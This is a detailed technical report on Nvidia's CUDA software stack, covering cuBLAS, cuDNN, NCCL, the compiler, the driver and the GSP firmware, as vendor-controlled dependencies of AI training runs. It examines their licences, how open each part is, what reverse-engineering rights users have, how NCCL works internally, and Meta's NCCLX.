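# Nvidia's CUDA libraries, cuDNN and NCCL as vendor-controlled dependencies of AI training

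## What Nvidia software runs under a GPU training run?

CUDA, introduced in 2006, is Nvidia's platform for running general computation on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally built to draw 3D scenes. An AI training program on Nvidia GPUs runs on top of several layers of Nvidia software: mathematics libraries, a library for communication among GPUs, a compiler, a driver and firmware. Nvidia publishes some of these layers as source code, which programmers can read and change, and ships others only as binaries (compiled machine code).

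A CPU, a computer's ordinary processor, runs a few tens of instruction sequences (threads) at a time, each as fast as possible. A GPU runs thousands at once, each more slowly, but gets more done in total, as Nvidia's *Introduction* to its CUDA guide explains. This design suits neural networks because most of their arithmetic is matrix multiplication, where separate threads can compute separate entries of the result.

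A program that uses a GPU starts on the CPU. When it reaches work for the GPU, it launches a GPU kernel, a function that many GPU threads execute in parallel, often millions of them according to Nvidia's *Programming Model*. A matrix multiplication typically runs as one GPU kernel. A GPU kernel is different from the operating-system kernel, which is the core of Linux and controls the whole machine.

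Training adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well. In one training step the model processes a batch of examples, and the program computes a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output was. The program then works backwards through the model to find the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed. Finally it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version the update is

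w ← w − ηg

where w is a weight, g its gradient and η a small number, the learning rate. A training run repeats this step a great many times, so a small systematic error in g has many chances to accumulate.

### One training step, from PyTorch downwards

Researchers write most of their code in a framework such as PyTorch, an open-source library for building and training neural networks. PyTorch hands most of the heavy arithmetic to other libraries. For example, when a layer of a model multiplies an input matrix X by a weight matrix W (Y = XW), PyTorch calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed library of matrix and vector operations. cuBLAS has an older general interface and a newer one, cuBLASLt, with more options for matrix multiplication. PyTorch's late-2024 code defaulted to the older interface even where both were present, and its documentation describes a setting that makes cuBLASLt the preferred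 choice. cuBLAS holds many GPU kernels for the same multiplication and uses a heuristic to propose which to use for a given problem.

The backward pass also uses cuBLAS. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, then the gradient for the weights is XᵀG, and the gradient passed to the layer below is GWᵀ. One layer therefore requires three matrix multiplications per step, and a wrong entry in XᵀG goes directly into the weight update.

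Language models also rely on attention, the operation by which each position in a text draws on other positions in proportion to their relevance. Its usual form is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are matrices that the model computes from the text, d is the width of Q and K, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network operations, can compute this as a single fused operation. The calling program describes the computation as a graph of operations, and cuDNN selects an execution plan for the GPU. PyTorch has separate switches for cuDNN attention, flash attention, a memory-efficient variant and a plain mathematical implementation, so a training run may compute attention without cuDNN.

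So far everything has happened on one GPU. Large runs use many, and in the simplest arrangement every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Each GPU then ends up with a different gradient. Before the update the GPUs have to agree on the average:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

An all-reduce computes the sum. It is a collective (an operation that many GPUs carry out together) that adds up the values from all GPUs and gives each one the total. PyTorch uses an all-reduce to sum gradients in its data-parallel training, and at the start of the run it broadcasts one process's copy of the model to all the others. It can do this through three communication libraries, including Nvidia's *NCCL*, which moves the data over NVLink and PCIe connections inside a machine and over InfiniBand or ordinary TCP/IP networks between machines. Although NCCL is open source, *Demystifying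 NCCL* (2025), an in-depth analysis of the library, found its internal mechanisms insufficiently documented. If one GPU computes a wrong gradient, the all-reduce carries the error into the total and from there into every copy of the model.

cuBLAS, cuDNN and NCCL all reach the GPU by the same route. They call the CUDA runtime, a library for tasks such as allocating GPU memory and launching GPU kernels. The runtime is built on a lower-level interface that the driver exposes, as Nvidia's *The CUDA platform* sets out, and a program can also call that lower interface directly. On Linux the code behind it is chiefly libcuda, the user-space driver, which runs inside the training process and passes work on to the kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating-system kernel. An early Nvidia document, Nvidia's *CUDA Architecture Overview*, already drew this line: the operating-system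 side handles hardware initialisation and configuration, and the user-mode side gives developers their interface. What this report calls the kernel module is in practice a set of five files, which Nvidia lists as nvidia.ko, nvidia-modeset.ko, nvidia-uvm.ko, nvidia-drm.ko and nvidia-peermem.ko.

The lowest layer is firmware that runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor inside the GPU. The GSP takes over starting up and managing the GPU, which the driver used to do on the CPU, but it does none of the model's arithmetic. According to Nvidia's *GSP Firmware*, the firmware comes with the driver, which uses it by default on GPUs that have a GSP. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes Nvidia's description of the driver's resource manager as having one portion on the CPU and another on the GSP, so the firmware is better understood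 as part of the driver.

### From source code to machine code

Every GPU kernel in that walk-through was compiled from source code. Nvidia's compiler, nvcc, sends the CPU part of a source file to an ordinary compiler such as gcc and the GPU part to what Nvidia describes as its proprietary compilers and assembler.

The GPU part is compiled in two stages. The compiler first produces PTX, Nvidia's documented intermediate code for a virtual processor. The assembler ptxas then turns the PTX into SASS, the largely undocumented machine code for a particular GPU generation, and packs it into a cubin file. Nvidia's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* follows a GPU kernel that adds two lists of numbers. Its central line of C++, c[index] = a[index] + b[index], becomes address arithmetic, two loads from memory, an addition and a store in PTX. Nvidia notes that ptxas behaves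 more like a compiler than a traditional assembler, because PTX is more abstract than real hardware instructions. Checking the PTX is therefore not enough to verify what the GPU will execute.

The second stage can also happen later, on the machine that runs the program. A library or application stores its GPU code in a container called a fatbin, which may hold PTX as well as cubins for several GPU generations. A cubin built for compute capability 8.6 (Nvidia's version number for a GPU's features) will run on a GPU of capability 8.9 but not on one of capability 9.0. If none of the cubins can run on the GPU, the driver uses its own compiler to compile the PTX at run time. This allows a program built for Nvidia's Turing GPUs in 2018 to run on a Blackwell GPU in 2025.

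A driver update can also change a program's arithmetic code even if nobody has edited the program. The driver caches the code it compiles and discards that cache at every upgrade so that programs benefit from the newer compiler. Developers who want fixed machine code can ship a cubin for the exact GPU they use.

Writing GPU kernels in another language does not avoid these stages. Triton, OpenAI's language for GPU kernels, generates PTX, so its output still goes through Nvidia's tools. Nvidia's *Focus on Your Algorithm* introduced a second intermediate format alongside PTX, available since CUDA 13.1, for programs that work on blocks of data, or tiles. Nvidia's software compiles this format too, using either a separate tool called tileiras or the driver, according to Nvidia's *CUDA Tile IR*.

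Users don't have to compile much of the stack themselves. Nvidia compiles cuBLAS and the cuDNN backend, which does the computation beneath cuDNN's open frontend, before distributing them. NCCL is available as an official build or as source code that users can compile. The open version of the kernel module also comes precompiled, unless an administrator chooses to build it. Compiling NCCL from source still requires a CUDA installation, so the GPU code in a user-compiled NCCL has passed through closed tools.

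### Where each component runs

On Linux, a library has the same permissions as the process that loads it. cuBLAS needs only matrices to do its work, but it runs with the same access to files and networks as the training program. Its binary contains CPU code as well as GPU code, and the CPU code could in principle use that access. The privileges below are based on where each component runs and are not evidence that any component has been compromised.

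| Component | Job | Where it runs | Privileges that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| cuBLAS | Matrix and vector operations | Training process, with GPU kernels on the GPU | All that the training process has: weights, gradients, data in memory, permitted files and connections |
| cuDNN | Attention, convolution and other neural-network operations | Training process, with GPU kernels on the GPU | Same as cuBLAS |
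| NCCL | Collectives among GPUs | Training process, with GPU kernels on the GPU | Same as cuBLAS; in multi-machine runs it already exchanges data with the other machines |
| nvcc and ptxas | Turning source code into PTX and SASS | A process on the build machine, or on the training machine if code is compiled there | Those of the account that runs the build, and control over the machine code produced |
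| User-space driver | Loading GPU code, compiling PTX when needed, launching GPU kernels | Training process | Same as the training process, with a view of all the GPU code it loads |
| Kernel module | Initialising the GPU and controlling access to it | Operating-system kernel | Full control of the machine, including other users' processes |
| GSP firmware | Starting and managing the chip | Management processor inside the GPU | Control over how the GPU operates, outside the operating system's process permissions |

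Running a training job under a restricted account limits what the software in the first three rows and the user-space driver can access. It does much less to limit the kernel module, which already has full control of the machine.

### What "vendor-controlled" means

Here, a component is vendor-controlled to the extent that Nvidia decides what to release, when, on what terms and how long to support it. The licences set the terms and differ between components. The other decisions appear in Nvidia's release notes.

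Nvidia's control is plainest in how long it supports hardware and operating systems. CUDA 13.0 removed compilation and library support for three older GPU generations, Maxwell, Pascal and Volta, and Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.2 Update 2* ended support for the Ubuntu 20.04 operating system. Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support* announced only preview support for the new Rubin GPUs, with general availability to follow in a later release. Nvidia also decides which GPUs and driver components work together. Blackwell and later GPUs run only with the open version of the kernel module, and all parts of the driver must come from the same release. Developers can change the module's published source, but they must still pair it with the closed user-space driver of the same version.

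Nvidia's control over when updates ship matters most when its software has a fault. In 13.2 Update 2, Nvidia fixed a compiler fault, present since CUDA 12.8, that could leave stale or corrupted values in GPU kernels with nested branches. Nvidia did not fix a cuBLAS fault that could give wrong matrix products on some GPUs until 13.4 Update 1, though it had been present since CUDA 12.6 Update 2. Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1* also lists an unfixed fault that can make grouped matrix multiplications return incorrect results on Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. These multiplications are common in models that route each input to a few of many sub-networks. Nothing suggests that anyone planted these faults. Users could sometimes work around them by changing settings, but they could not fix and rebuild a closed library themselves.

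Nvidia's control has limits. An installed version keeps working after Nvidia releases a newer one, and the 12.x toolkits can still build programs for Volta. Existing CUDA 13 applications run on any driver from version 580 onwards, so operators have some choice about when to upgrade. They have less choice when they buy new hardware, because platforms first supported in CUDA 13.4 need a driver from the R615 branch or later.

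Vendor control of software is different from market share and hardware dependence. Market share measures how many buyers choose Nvidia, and a company could sell every GPU in the world while leaving its software to an independent foundation. Hardware dependence is about whether code will run on another maker's chips. NCCL, for example, is built for Nvidia GPUs, yet a user can alter and rebuild it without waiting for Nvidia. CUDA Tile IR also has a permissive open-source licence, but as of March 2026 Nvidia was accepting no outside contributions to it, so anyone who wanted a change in the official version could only report the problem and wait.

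## Which parts are open, which are closed, and what do the licences allow?

Nvidia publishes the source code of NCCL, the kernel modules, the cuDNN frontend and CUTLASS, a collection of C++ templates from which programmers build their own matrix-multiplication GPU kernels. It keeps cuBLAS, the cuDNN backend, the CUDA runtime, most of its compiler, the user-space driver and the GSP firmware closed. Published source is not always equally useful, though. A company can publish source that only it can compile, or source that compiles into a program the hardware refuses to run. Five tests help to tell such cases apart:

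1. Can outsiders read the source?
2. Can they build it?
3. Can they run the result on the hardware?
4. Does Nvidia accept changes from outside?
5. Can anyone match a binary that Nvidia ships to the published source?

To repair a bug, a user mostly needs to be able to build and run the code. Ruling out a malicious release requires confirming that the binary on the cluster matches the published source, since the source could be harmless and the binary a different program.

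| Test | NCCL | Kernel modules (open version) | cuDNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the source | Yes | Yes, one snapshot per driver release | Frontend only |
| Build it | Yes, with Nvidia's closed CUDA compiler | Yes, with ordinary Linux compilers | Frontend only |
| Run the result | Yes, in place of Nvidia's build | Yes, with the closed user-space driver and firmware of the same release | A rebuilt frontend runs, but still calls the closed backend |
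| Outside changes | At Nvidia's discretion | At Nvidia's discretion | Frontend at Nvidia's discretion; backend none |
| Match binary to source | No documented procedure | No documented procedure | Impossible for the backend, which has no public source |

NCCL and the kernel modules do well in every row except the last. Compiling the same source produces identical files only if the builder also uses the same compiler version, settings and details such as file paths and timestamps. Some open-source projects publish all of this so that outsiders can rebuild a release and compare it with the official file. Nvidia's instructions for the open kernel modules explain how to build a working module, but not how to reproduce the precompiled one in Nvidia's installer.

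The Linux command modinfo reports an installed module's licence as "Dual MIT/GPL" for the open version and "NVIDIA" for the closed one, so an administrator can use it to check which version a machine has. But whoever compiles the module also writes this licence label, so it doesn't prove what source code went in.

NCCL's compiled packages leave a similar gap. The *nvidia nccl cu13* page on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, offers NCCL 2.30.4 as two compiled files of about 213 MB each, with no source package. The page gives a hash for each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the download is the file Nvidia uploaded, but not which source code Nvidia compiled it from.

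### NCCL and its two sets of terms

Nvidia released the first version of NCCL as open source, but released version 2 in 2017 only as a binary. It published the source again in 2018, with version 2.3, under a BSD licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. Nvidia most recently changed the licence with version 2.29.7, moving to Apache 2.0, according to its *NCCL Release 2.29.7*. DepScope's *nvidia-nccl-cu13*, an automated record of package data, dates the upload of that version's Python package to 3 March 2026.

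Apache 2.0 is about as permissive as BSD, but it also covers patents, which the BSD text doesn't mention. Each contributor gives users a licence to any of its patents that its contribution necessarily infringes. Users lose that licence if they sue anyone claiming that the software infringes a patent. These patent terms matter to a company that maintains its own altered copy of NCCL. Anyone who redistributes altered files must mark them as changed.

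The licence lets users change their own copies but does not oblige Nvidia to adopt the changes. Nvidia does act on some outside reports, and the notes for 2.29.7 link four fixes to numbered issues on GitHub, the website where Nvidia hosts the code. Users may also read the source, but *Demystifying NCCL*, a paper with three Nvidia engineers among its authors, found that it is not easy to follow.

It is less clear what terms apply to the NCCL binaries that Nvidia compiles itself. The general terms of Nvidia's *NCCL Software License Agreement* (2026), issued in January, shortly before the move to Apache, forbid users to modify NCCL, reverse engineer software they receive in compiled form, or use it to develop competing products. Those terms date from October 2016. In Nvidia's 2024 copy, the supplement on NCCL binaries is dated December 2017, when NCCL version 2 had no public source.

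Nvidia kept listing this agreement after the switch. Its documentation index, *NCCL Release 2*, shows both the agreement and the old BSD licence beside releases 2.29.7, 2.30.3 and 2.30.7. In July 2026, Nvidia's documentation home page also listed both, with the BSD licence labelled as covering open-source NCCL and the restrictive agreement as covering simply NCCL. The packages don't settle which licence applies. ClickPy's *nvidia nccl cu11* lists an older NCCL package, for CUDA 11, as "NVIDIA Proprietary Software", while PyPI's page for 2.30.4 names no licence.

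Nvidia may intend to keep separate terms for its binaries, or it may not have updated the pages. The second seems more likely, because the index also still lists the BSD licence, even though Nvidia announced its replacement in the release notes. But a user who needs to be certain of the right to modify NCCL should compile it from the Apache-licensed source. The question affects many ordinary installations, because the standard install command on Nvidia's download page, which now names version 2.32.6, fetches a compiled package.

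### cuDNN, cuBLAS and CUTLASS

The cuDNN frontend is open source under the permissive MIT licence. Nvidia says most users access cuDNN through it. Its source code shows what a program requests from the backend, but the code that chooses and runs the GPU kernels is closed.

Nvidia distributes the cuDNN backend only in compiled form. The PyPI package *nvidia cudnn cu13* provides version 9.25.1 as files of 408 to 601 MB, depending on the platform, and contains no source code. The files don't contain all the GPU code in its final form, because cuDNN generates kernels for common combinations of operations while the program is running. It includes pre-written kernels for special patterns such as attention.

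cuDNN's open frontend is little help when a fault lies in the closed backend. For example, Nvidia's *Release Notes* for cuDNN 9.28.1 warn that one of the backend's methods for fused matrix multiplication might give incorrect results when the two inputs have different batch sizes and cuDNN has to repeat one of them to fit. Nvidia plans a fix, but until then users can only avoid that method, and they can't find the cause by reading the frontend code.

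cuBLAS has no open half. The nearest thing to published source is CUTLASS, which Nvidia released in 2017 under a BSD licence. Developers can read it, change it and ship GPU kernels built from it. It shows how a fast matrix multiplication on an Nvidia GPU can work, but it isn't the source of cuBLAS, and a developer who has studied every line of CUTLASS still can't say which instructions cuBLAS will run for a given pair of matrices. CUTLASS has also become less uniformly open. Version 4, in 2025, added a way to write GPU kernels in Python, which Nvidia put under its own agreement instead of the BSD licence.

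### The runtime, the compiler and the user-space driver

Programmers can read the CUDA runtime's header files, which list its functions and the arguments they take. The code behind those functions is closed.

The compiler is partly open. Nvidia built much of it on LLVM, an open-source toolkit for making compilers, and in 2012 it contributed code for generating PTX to the LLVM project, so open-source tools can compile source code to PTX. But LLVM's licence does not oblige companies to publish what they build on it, and Nvidia keeps its own front end and optimiser closed. It has also never opened ptxas, the program that turns PTX into machine code.

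Some smaller parts of the CUDA toolkit are open source. CUDA-GDB, a debugger, is licensed under version 3 of the GPL, which requires people who distribute altered versions to provide the source code. Thrust, a library of parallel algorithms, is licensed under Apache 2.0.

The user-space driver is closed on every system. Nvidia ships the same user-space files with either version of the kernel modules, so libcuda and the compiler inside the driver stay closed even if a machine uses the open modules.

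### How the kernel modules became open

Nvidia historically shipped closed kernel modules. In May 2022, with driver R515, it published the source of an alternative version and let users choose between the MIT licence and version 2 of the GPL. The GPL option also has a technical use, because Linux reserves some internal functions for modules that declare a GPL-compatible licence. The first release targeted data-centre GPUs, and support for gaming and workstation cards was still in alpha.

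Two years later Nvidia made the open version the default. *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* (Armstrong, 2024), a post on the company's developer blog, reported that the open version had matched or exceeded the closed one in application performance and that the switch would come with driver R560. Many machines switched through an ordinary package installation. With CUDA 12.5, installing the "cuda" package brought in the closed version of driver 555. From CUDA 12.6, the same command brought in the open version of driver 560, though administrators could still choose the closed one.

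Blackwell and later GPUs require the open modules. Armstrong lists them as a requirement for Grace Hopper too, which combines a Hopper GPU with Nvidia's own CPU. The documentation for driver 595.84 still lists closed modules as an option for Turing, Ampere, Ada and Hopper GPUs, but several features on those GPUs require the open modules. These include direct transfers between storage and GPU memory, and confidential computing, which protects a workload's data from the machine's operator. GPUs older than Turing can't use the open modules.

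Nvidia develops its open-source driver code internally rather than in public, and publishes a snapshot of it, a complete copy with a version tag, at each driver release. It builds the open and closed versions from the same underlying source. When Nvidia launched the project, it invited outside patches but warned that approved ones would arrive in a later snapshot and might not appear as separate edits.

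An outsider can compare two snapshots and see every line that differs, but not the individual edits, the reasons for them or the reviewers' discussion. A one-line security fix may sit among thousands of lines that add support for a new GPU. If Nvidia adds something and removes it before the next release, the public never sees it. A malicious edit would be easier to spot in a daily history, where readers could check whether it matched its stated explanation. One security advantage of snapshots is that attackers can't study a fix before users can install it.

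### What moved into the firmware

On GPUs from Turing onwards, Nvidia moved start-up and management work from the kernel module into GSP firmware, which the published source doesn't cover. The open modules need this firmware, so they don't support GPUs older than Turing. The closed modules can run some GPUs with the firmware switched off. Nvidia says GPUs start more slowly with the open modules than in that setup. It also lists longer delays when a GPU enters or leaves some sleep states, because the driver has to restore the GSP's state too.

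Outsiders can now read kernel code that has full control of the machine, which is a real improvement on a closed module. But part of the management work has moved into GSP firmware, which they can't read. This firmware is large. Phoronix put the files at 62 MB when Nvidia submitted them to Linux's shared firmware collection.

GSP firmware fails all five tests. Its source is not public, so nobody outside Nvidia can build it or match the binary to its source code. Nvidia also signs the firmware, and the GPU checks the signature before running it, so someone who wrote a corrected version could not simply load it.

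### What the CUDA agreement forbids

Nvidia's *EULA* (2026) covers most of the closed components and applies to the CUDA toolkit and the driver. The edition cited here is for CUDA 13.3, with terms dated 26 January 2026. CUDA 13.5 has since come out, and the copy that comes with it may differ. The agreement allows developers to ship certain files with their applications, including cuBLAS, the CUDA runtime, libcuda and the driver's PTX compiler. Tools outside that list, such as nvcc and ptxas, are for internal use only. If a component has its own licence, that licence prevails in a conflict, so the restrictions below don't cancel the rights that come with CUDA-GDB or Thrust.

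Four restrictions bear on inspection and repair:

- Users may not reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble any part of the software. To disassemble a program is to list its machine instructions; to decompile it is to reconstruct something like the original source.
- Users may not modify the software, apart from sample code that Nvidia provides as source.
- Users may not bypass or disable any encryption, security or authentication mechanism in it.
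- Users may not reverse engineer the output of Nvidia's tools in order to translate it for hardware from another maker.

The restriction on translation is the newest of the four and the only one missing from Nvidia's November 2020 agreement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* reported that Nvidia had included it in its online terms since 2021 and later added it to the files that come with CUDA 11.6 and newer versions.

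cuDNN has an agreement of its own, and Anaconda, which distributes Python packages, places cuDNN 9.17 under it. An archived edition from Nvidia, for cuDNN 8.6, barred reverse engineering, decompiling and disassembly in the same words as the CUDA agreement. Since that edition belongs to the previous major version, a researcher who wants to examine cuDNN 9.28.1 has to check the current terms first.

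The CUDA agreement bans reverse engineering, with no exception for security research or local law. The NCCL agreement exempts decompiling and disassembly from its ban where the law specifically requires that people be free to do them. The CUDA agreement has only a general provision that if a court finds a term illegal or unenforceable, the court narrows that term and the rest of the agreement stands. Local law can therefore still override the CUDA ban, but users have to find the exception in the law itself.

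Legal protection for reverse engineering varies by country. The European Union's 2009 Software Directive lets a lawful user decompile a program where this is necessary to make another program work with it, and voids contract terms that forbid this. In *Top System* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation, subject to any conditions in the contract. That could help a company with a faulty copy of cuBLAS, but it less clearly gives a right to search a working library for hidden behaviour. American law offers weaker protection against contractual bans. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a federal appeals court enforced a licence term against reverse engineering. Under Nvidia's agreement, the law of the United States and Delaware applies, and disputes go to courts in Santa Clara County, California.

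Security researchers can still do a good deal within these restrictions. The agreement lets them run cuBLAS on chosen matrices and compare the results with those of another library. They can read and modify NCCL and the open kernel modules. They can also disassemble GPU code that they compiled themselves, since the clause on output forbids this only for translation to other hardware, and Nvidia supplies a disassembler, nvdisasm, with the toolkit. But the ban covers cuBLAS itself, so they may not disassemble it to look for anything unexpected, or patch a faulty instruction in it even for private use.

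Nvidia can end a user's licence if the user breaks the terms and doesn't fix the breach within 30 days of being notified, or immediately if the user has violated Nvidia's intellectual property rights. The user must then stop using the software and destroy every copy. This might be a nuisance for an academic with one GPU, but a company that trains its models on Nvidia hardware would have to stop training. Such a company has a strong reason to ask Nvidia for written permission before its security team disassembles the software.

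The standard terms give developers little in return for these limits. Nvidia provides the software "as is", may issue patches "at its option", and caps its total liability under the agreement at ten US dollars. If a fault in cuBLAS ruined a training run that cost millions, the developer could claim almost nothing under the contract and would have no contractual right to inspect the library's code to find the cause.

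## How does NCCL work, and how far can users change it?

Users may rewrite NCCL's source code, but they can make many changes through its settings, plugins and programming interface instead. Meta wanted more than these allow when it prepared to train its Llama 4 language models, so it built its own version of NCCL.

### Mapping the cluster

Before a training run can exchange data, its processes set up a communicator, a group of GPUs that will run collectives together. Each process detects how the GPUs and network cards in its machine are connected, then shares this information with the other processes. According to Nvidia's *Environment Variables*, an administrator can also supply a file that describes all or part of the layout, and NCCL loads it before it detects the hardware.

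NCCL then picks a route between each pair of GPUs that need to communicate. Inside a machine, it prefers NVLink and falls back on PCIe, according to *Demystifying NCCL*, which analyzes version 2.19.1. If two GPUs are attached to different CPU sockets, the data may travel faster through main memory. Between machines, NCCL can use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets network cards move data between the machines' memory with very little CPU work. Without RDMA, it uses ordinary TCP/IP connections.

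NCCL arranges the GPUs into rings and trees. In a ring, each GPU receives from one neighbour and sends to the other. In a tree, partial sums travel up to a root GPU, and the total travels back down. Machines in the middle of a tree do more work, so NCCL builds two overlapping trees and places no machine in the middle of both.

### Choosing an algorithm and a protocol

A ring uses bandwidth well but needs many sequential transfers. An all-reduce around a ring of 1,024 GPUs takes 2,046, which at 6 microseconds each add up to about 12 milliseconds, however little data there is. A tree needs far fewer sequential transfers, because each extra level roughly doubles the number of machines it can reach. *Demystifying NCCL* compared the two on 16 machines of the Swiss supercomputer Alps and found the ring faster for large messages and the tree faster for small ones.

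NCCL also chooses a protocol, which determines how a receiver knows that data has arrived:

| Protocol | How the receiver knows | Delay per transfer | Share of peak bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | It waits for a whole chunk, and a memory fence keeps the writes in order | About 6 microseconds | Nearly all |
| LL (low latency) | It checks a 4-byte flag that comes with every 4 bytes of data | About 1 microsecond | 25–50% |
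| LL128 | It checks an 8-byte flag that comes with every 120 bytes of data | About 2 microseconds | About 95% |

The LL128 protocol looks like the best compromise, but it works only on hardware that never splits or reorders a 128-byte write. NCCL turns it off on other hardware, and Nvidia warns that forcing it on there can corrupt data.

NCCL chooses between the combinations with a cost model that estimates how long each would take, given the message size, the number of GPUs and the connections between them. Nvidia's *Understanding NCCL Tuning to Accelerate GPU-to-GPU Communication* gives an example with 32 GPUs in four machines. A tree with LL was fastest for all-reduces of up to 96 KiB, a tree with LL128 from there to 12 MiB, a ring with LL128 from 12 to 96 MiB, and a ring with Simple above that.

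### Running the collective

NCCL runs a collective operation as a GPU kernel. It divides the data among several channels, and each channel gets its own block of GPU threads on a separate streaming multiprocessor, one of the GPU's processing units. These threads do the additions and copy data between buffers.

The GPU kernel relies on a CPU thread, called a proxy thread, to send data to other machines. The kernel copies a chunk of gradients from the program's memory into an NCCL buffer, and the proxy thread then has the network card send it. On the other machine, the chunk arrives in another NCCL buffer, and the GPU kernel there adds it to its own data or copies it to its destination. With the Simple protocol, each channel has a 4 MiB buffer divided into eight slots, so the GPU can fill one slot while the network card sends another.

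### A ring all-reduce on four GPUs

Suppose that four GPUs each hold a full set of gradients of size S. GPU 0 sends to GPU 1, GPU 1 to GPU 2, GPU 2 to GPU 3, and GPU 3 back to GPU 0. NCCL divides each set into four quarters. If the first quarter is a₀ on GPU 0, a₁ on GPU 1 and so on, it travels round the ring like this:

| Step | Route | Data sent | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPU 0 → GPU 1 | a₀ | Adds a₁ |
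| 2 | GPU 1 → GPU 2 | a₀ + a₁ | Adds a₂ |
| 3 | GPU 2 → GPU 3 | a₀ + a₁ + a₂ | Adds a₃ and stores the total, A |
| 4 | GPU 3 → GPU 0 | A | Stores A and passes it on |
| 5 | GPU 0 → GPU 1 | A | Stores A and passes it on |
| 6 | GPU 1 → GPU 2 | A | Stores A |

The other three quarters follow the same route at the same time, each starting from a different GPU, so in every step each GPU sends one quarter and every link is in use. After six steps, all four GPUs have all four totals.

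Each GPU has sent six quarters, or 1.5S. With N GPUs, NCCL splits the data into N parts. Each part needs N − 1 steps to collect every GPU's contribution and another N − 1 to reach every GPU. Since a GPU sends one part of size S/N in each step, it sends in total

2(N − 1) × S/N = 2(N − 1)/N × S

With 8 GB of gradients, each GPU sends 12 GB when there are four GPUs and 14 GB when there are eight. The amount never reaches 16 GB, however many GPUs join. If one of the four GPUs instead collected everyone's gradients and sent back the total, it would have to receive 24 GB and send 24 GB while the other links sat mostly unused. Nvidia's benchmark program, nccl-tests, uses the ratio of data sent to gradient size to convert the speed of an all-reduce into a figure that users can compare with their hardware's speed. A thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?*, quotes the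 code.

If GPU 1 added its share wrongly in step 1, the four copies of the model would still stay identical, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

### Changing NCCL from outside

The simplest way to change NCCL's behaviour is through environment variables, which are named settings defined outside the program. NCCL_ALGO restricts which algorithms NCCL can use, and NCCL_PROTO restricts which protocols. For example, setting NCCL_ALGO to "allreduce:^tree" rules out tree algorithms for all-reduces without affecting other collectives. An administrator can apply these settings to a whole machine through a configuration file.

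Nvidia's *Performance and tuning* discourages leaving the common tuning variables set in production, because a value that helps in one benchmark can slow down something else. Each variable also applies to every communicator in the process. *NCCL Release 2.31.2* introduced a way for a program to choose the algorithm for an individual collective.

Plugins can do more. They are compiled libraries that NCCL loads into the training process, and there are four main kinds:

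- A network plugin replaces the code that moves data between machines. It lets a network supplier update its part without rebuilding NCCL, as AMD's *Using the NCCL Net plugin API* explains. Nvidia has one for its own Spectrum-X and Quantum networks that recovers from failed links.
- A tuner plugin overrides the cost model's choice of algorithm and protocol.
- A profiler plugin receives timings for each collective.
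- An environment plugin supplies settings from a source such as a database. Nvidia's *Fusing Communication and Compute with New Device API and Copy Engine Collectives* announced this kind with version 2.28.

In the example with 32 GPUs, NCCL's default choices were poor for messages between about 4 MB and 512 MB, and a tuner plugin fixed them. NCCL gives the plugin a table of estimated times for each combination of algorithm and protocol, and the plugin sets its preferred entry to zero so that NCCL picks it. A tuner plugin can only choose among algorithms that NCCL already has. It also needs upkeep because, as Nvidia points out, an override can stop users from benefiting when a later version of NCCL makes better choices.

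An operator has to trust a plugin as much as NCCL itself, because plugins run as unverified machine code with all the privileges of the training process (Zheng, 2026, *NCCLbpf*). The documented failures were accidents. Memory and locking bugs in Nvidia's own Inspector profiler plugin crashed production training jobs. A malicious plugin would have the same access.

An operator might also load a plugin by accident. If no setting names a network plugin, NCCL looks for a file called libnccl-net.so and loads it if it exists. It searches for tuner and profiler plugins in a similar way. Anyone who can put a file with the right name where the system looks for libraries could run code inside the training process, although someone with that much access could often replace NCCL too. An operator who uses no plugins can set the variables for all three types to "none".

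As a remedy, Zheng proposes writing tuner and profiler plugins in eBPF, a format for small programs that a checker can examine before they run. The checker accepted seven safe test programs and rejected seven unsafe ones, and running a policy this way added 80 to 130 nanoseconds to each decision. On eight B300 GPUs, a policy of fewer than 20 lines raised all-reduce throughput by up to 27% for messages of 4 to 128 MiB by choosing the ring algorithm where NCCL would have used another. But the checker looks only for crashes, endless loops and memory errors, not bad decisions, so it also accepted a deliberately harmful policy that cut throughput by 87–95%.

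Programmers can also use NCCL from inside their own GPU kernels, through a device interface Nvidia added in version 2.28. These kernels can read and write another GPU's memory over NVLink, or start a network transfer without waiting for the CPU. The interface suits programs that closely mix communication with arithmetic. It doesn't change how NCCL's existing collectives work, so a user who wants a different all-reduce has to write one or modify NCCL.

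### Why Meta built NCCLX

Meta found that the design of standard NCCL hindered training at the scale of Llama 4. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems and Meta's replacement, NCCLX.

NCCL's GPU kernels compete with the model's arithmetic for the GPU's processing units. Even a plain transfer over the network typically occupied four blocks of 640 threads, mostly to copy data in and out of NCCL's buffers. The buffers also took up memory, and in early Llama 4 experiments NCCL used about 10 GB on each GPU, out of 80 GB on an H100.

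The copying also forced NCCL to send data in chunks of 128 to 512 KB. Meta's network joins several data-centre buildings, and a message between buildings takes 30 times as long to arrive as one within a rack, so chunks this small left the links between buildings idle much of the time.

NCCLX keeps the original NCCL code and adds a second transport layer, CTran. For standard collectives, users choose between the two with environment variables. In CTran, a CPU thread runs the algorithm. If a collective only moves data over the network, this thread has the network card send the data directly from the program's memory on one machine to the program's memory on the other. The GPU copies nothing and runs only a small kernel that waits for the data to arrive, so that later work doesn't start too early. An all-reduce also needs additions, which the GPU performs while the CPU thread handles the network.

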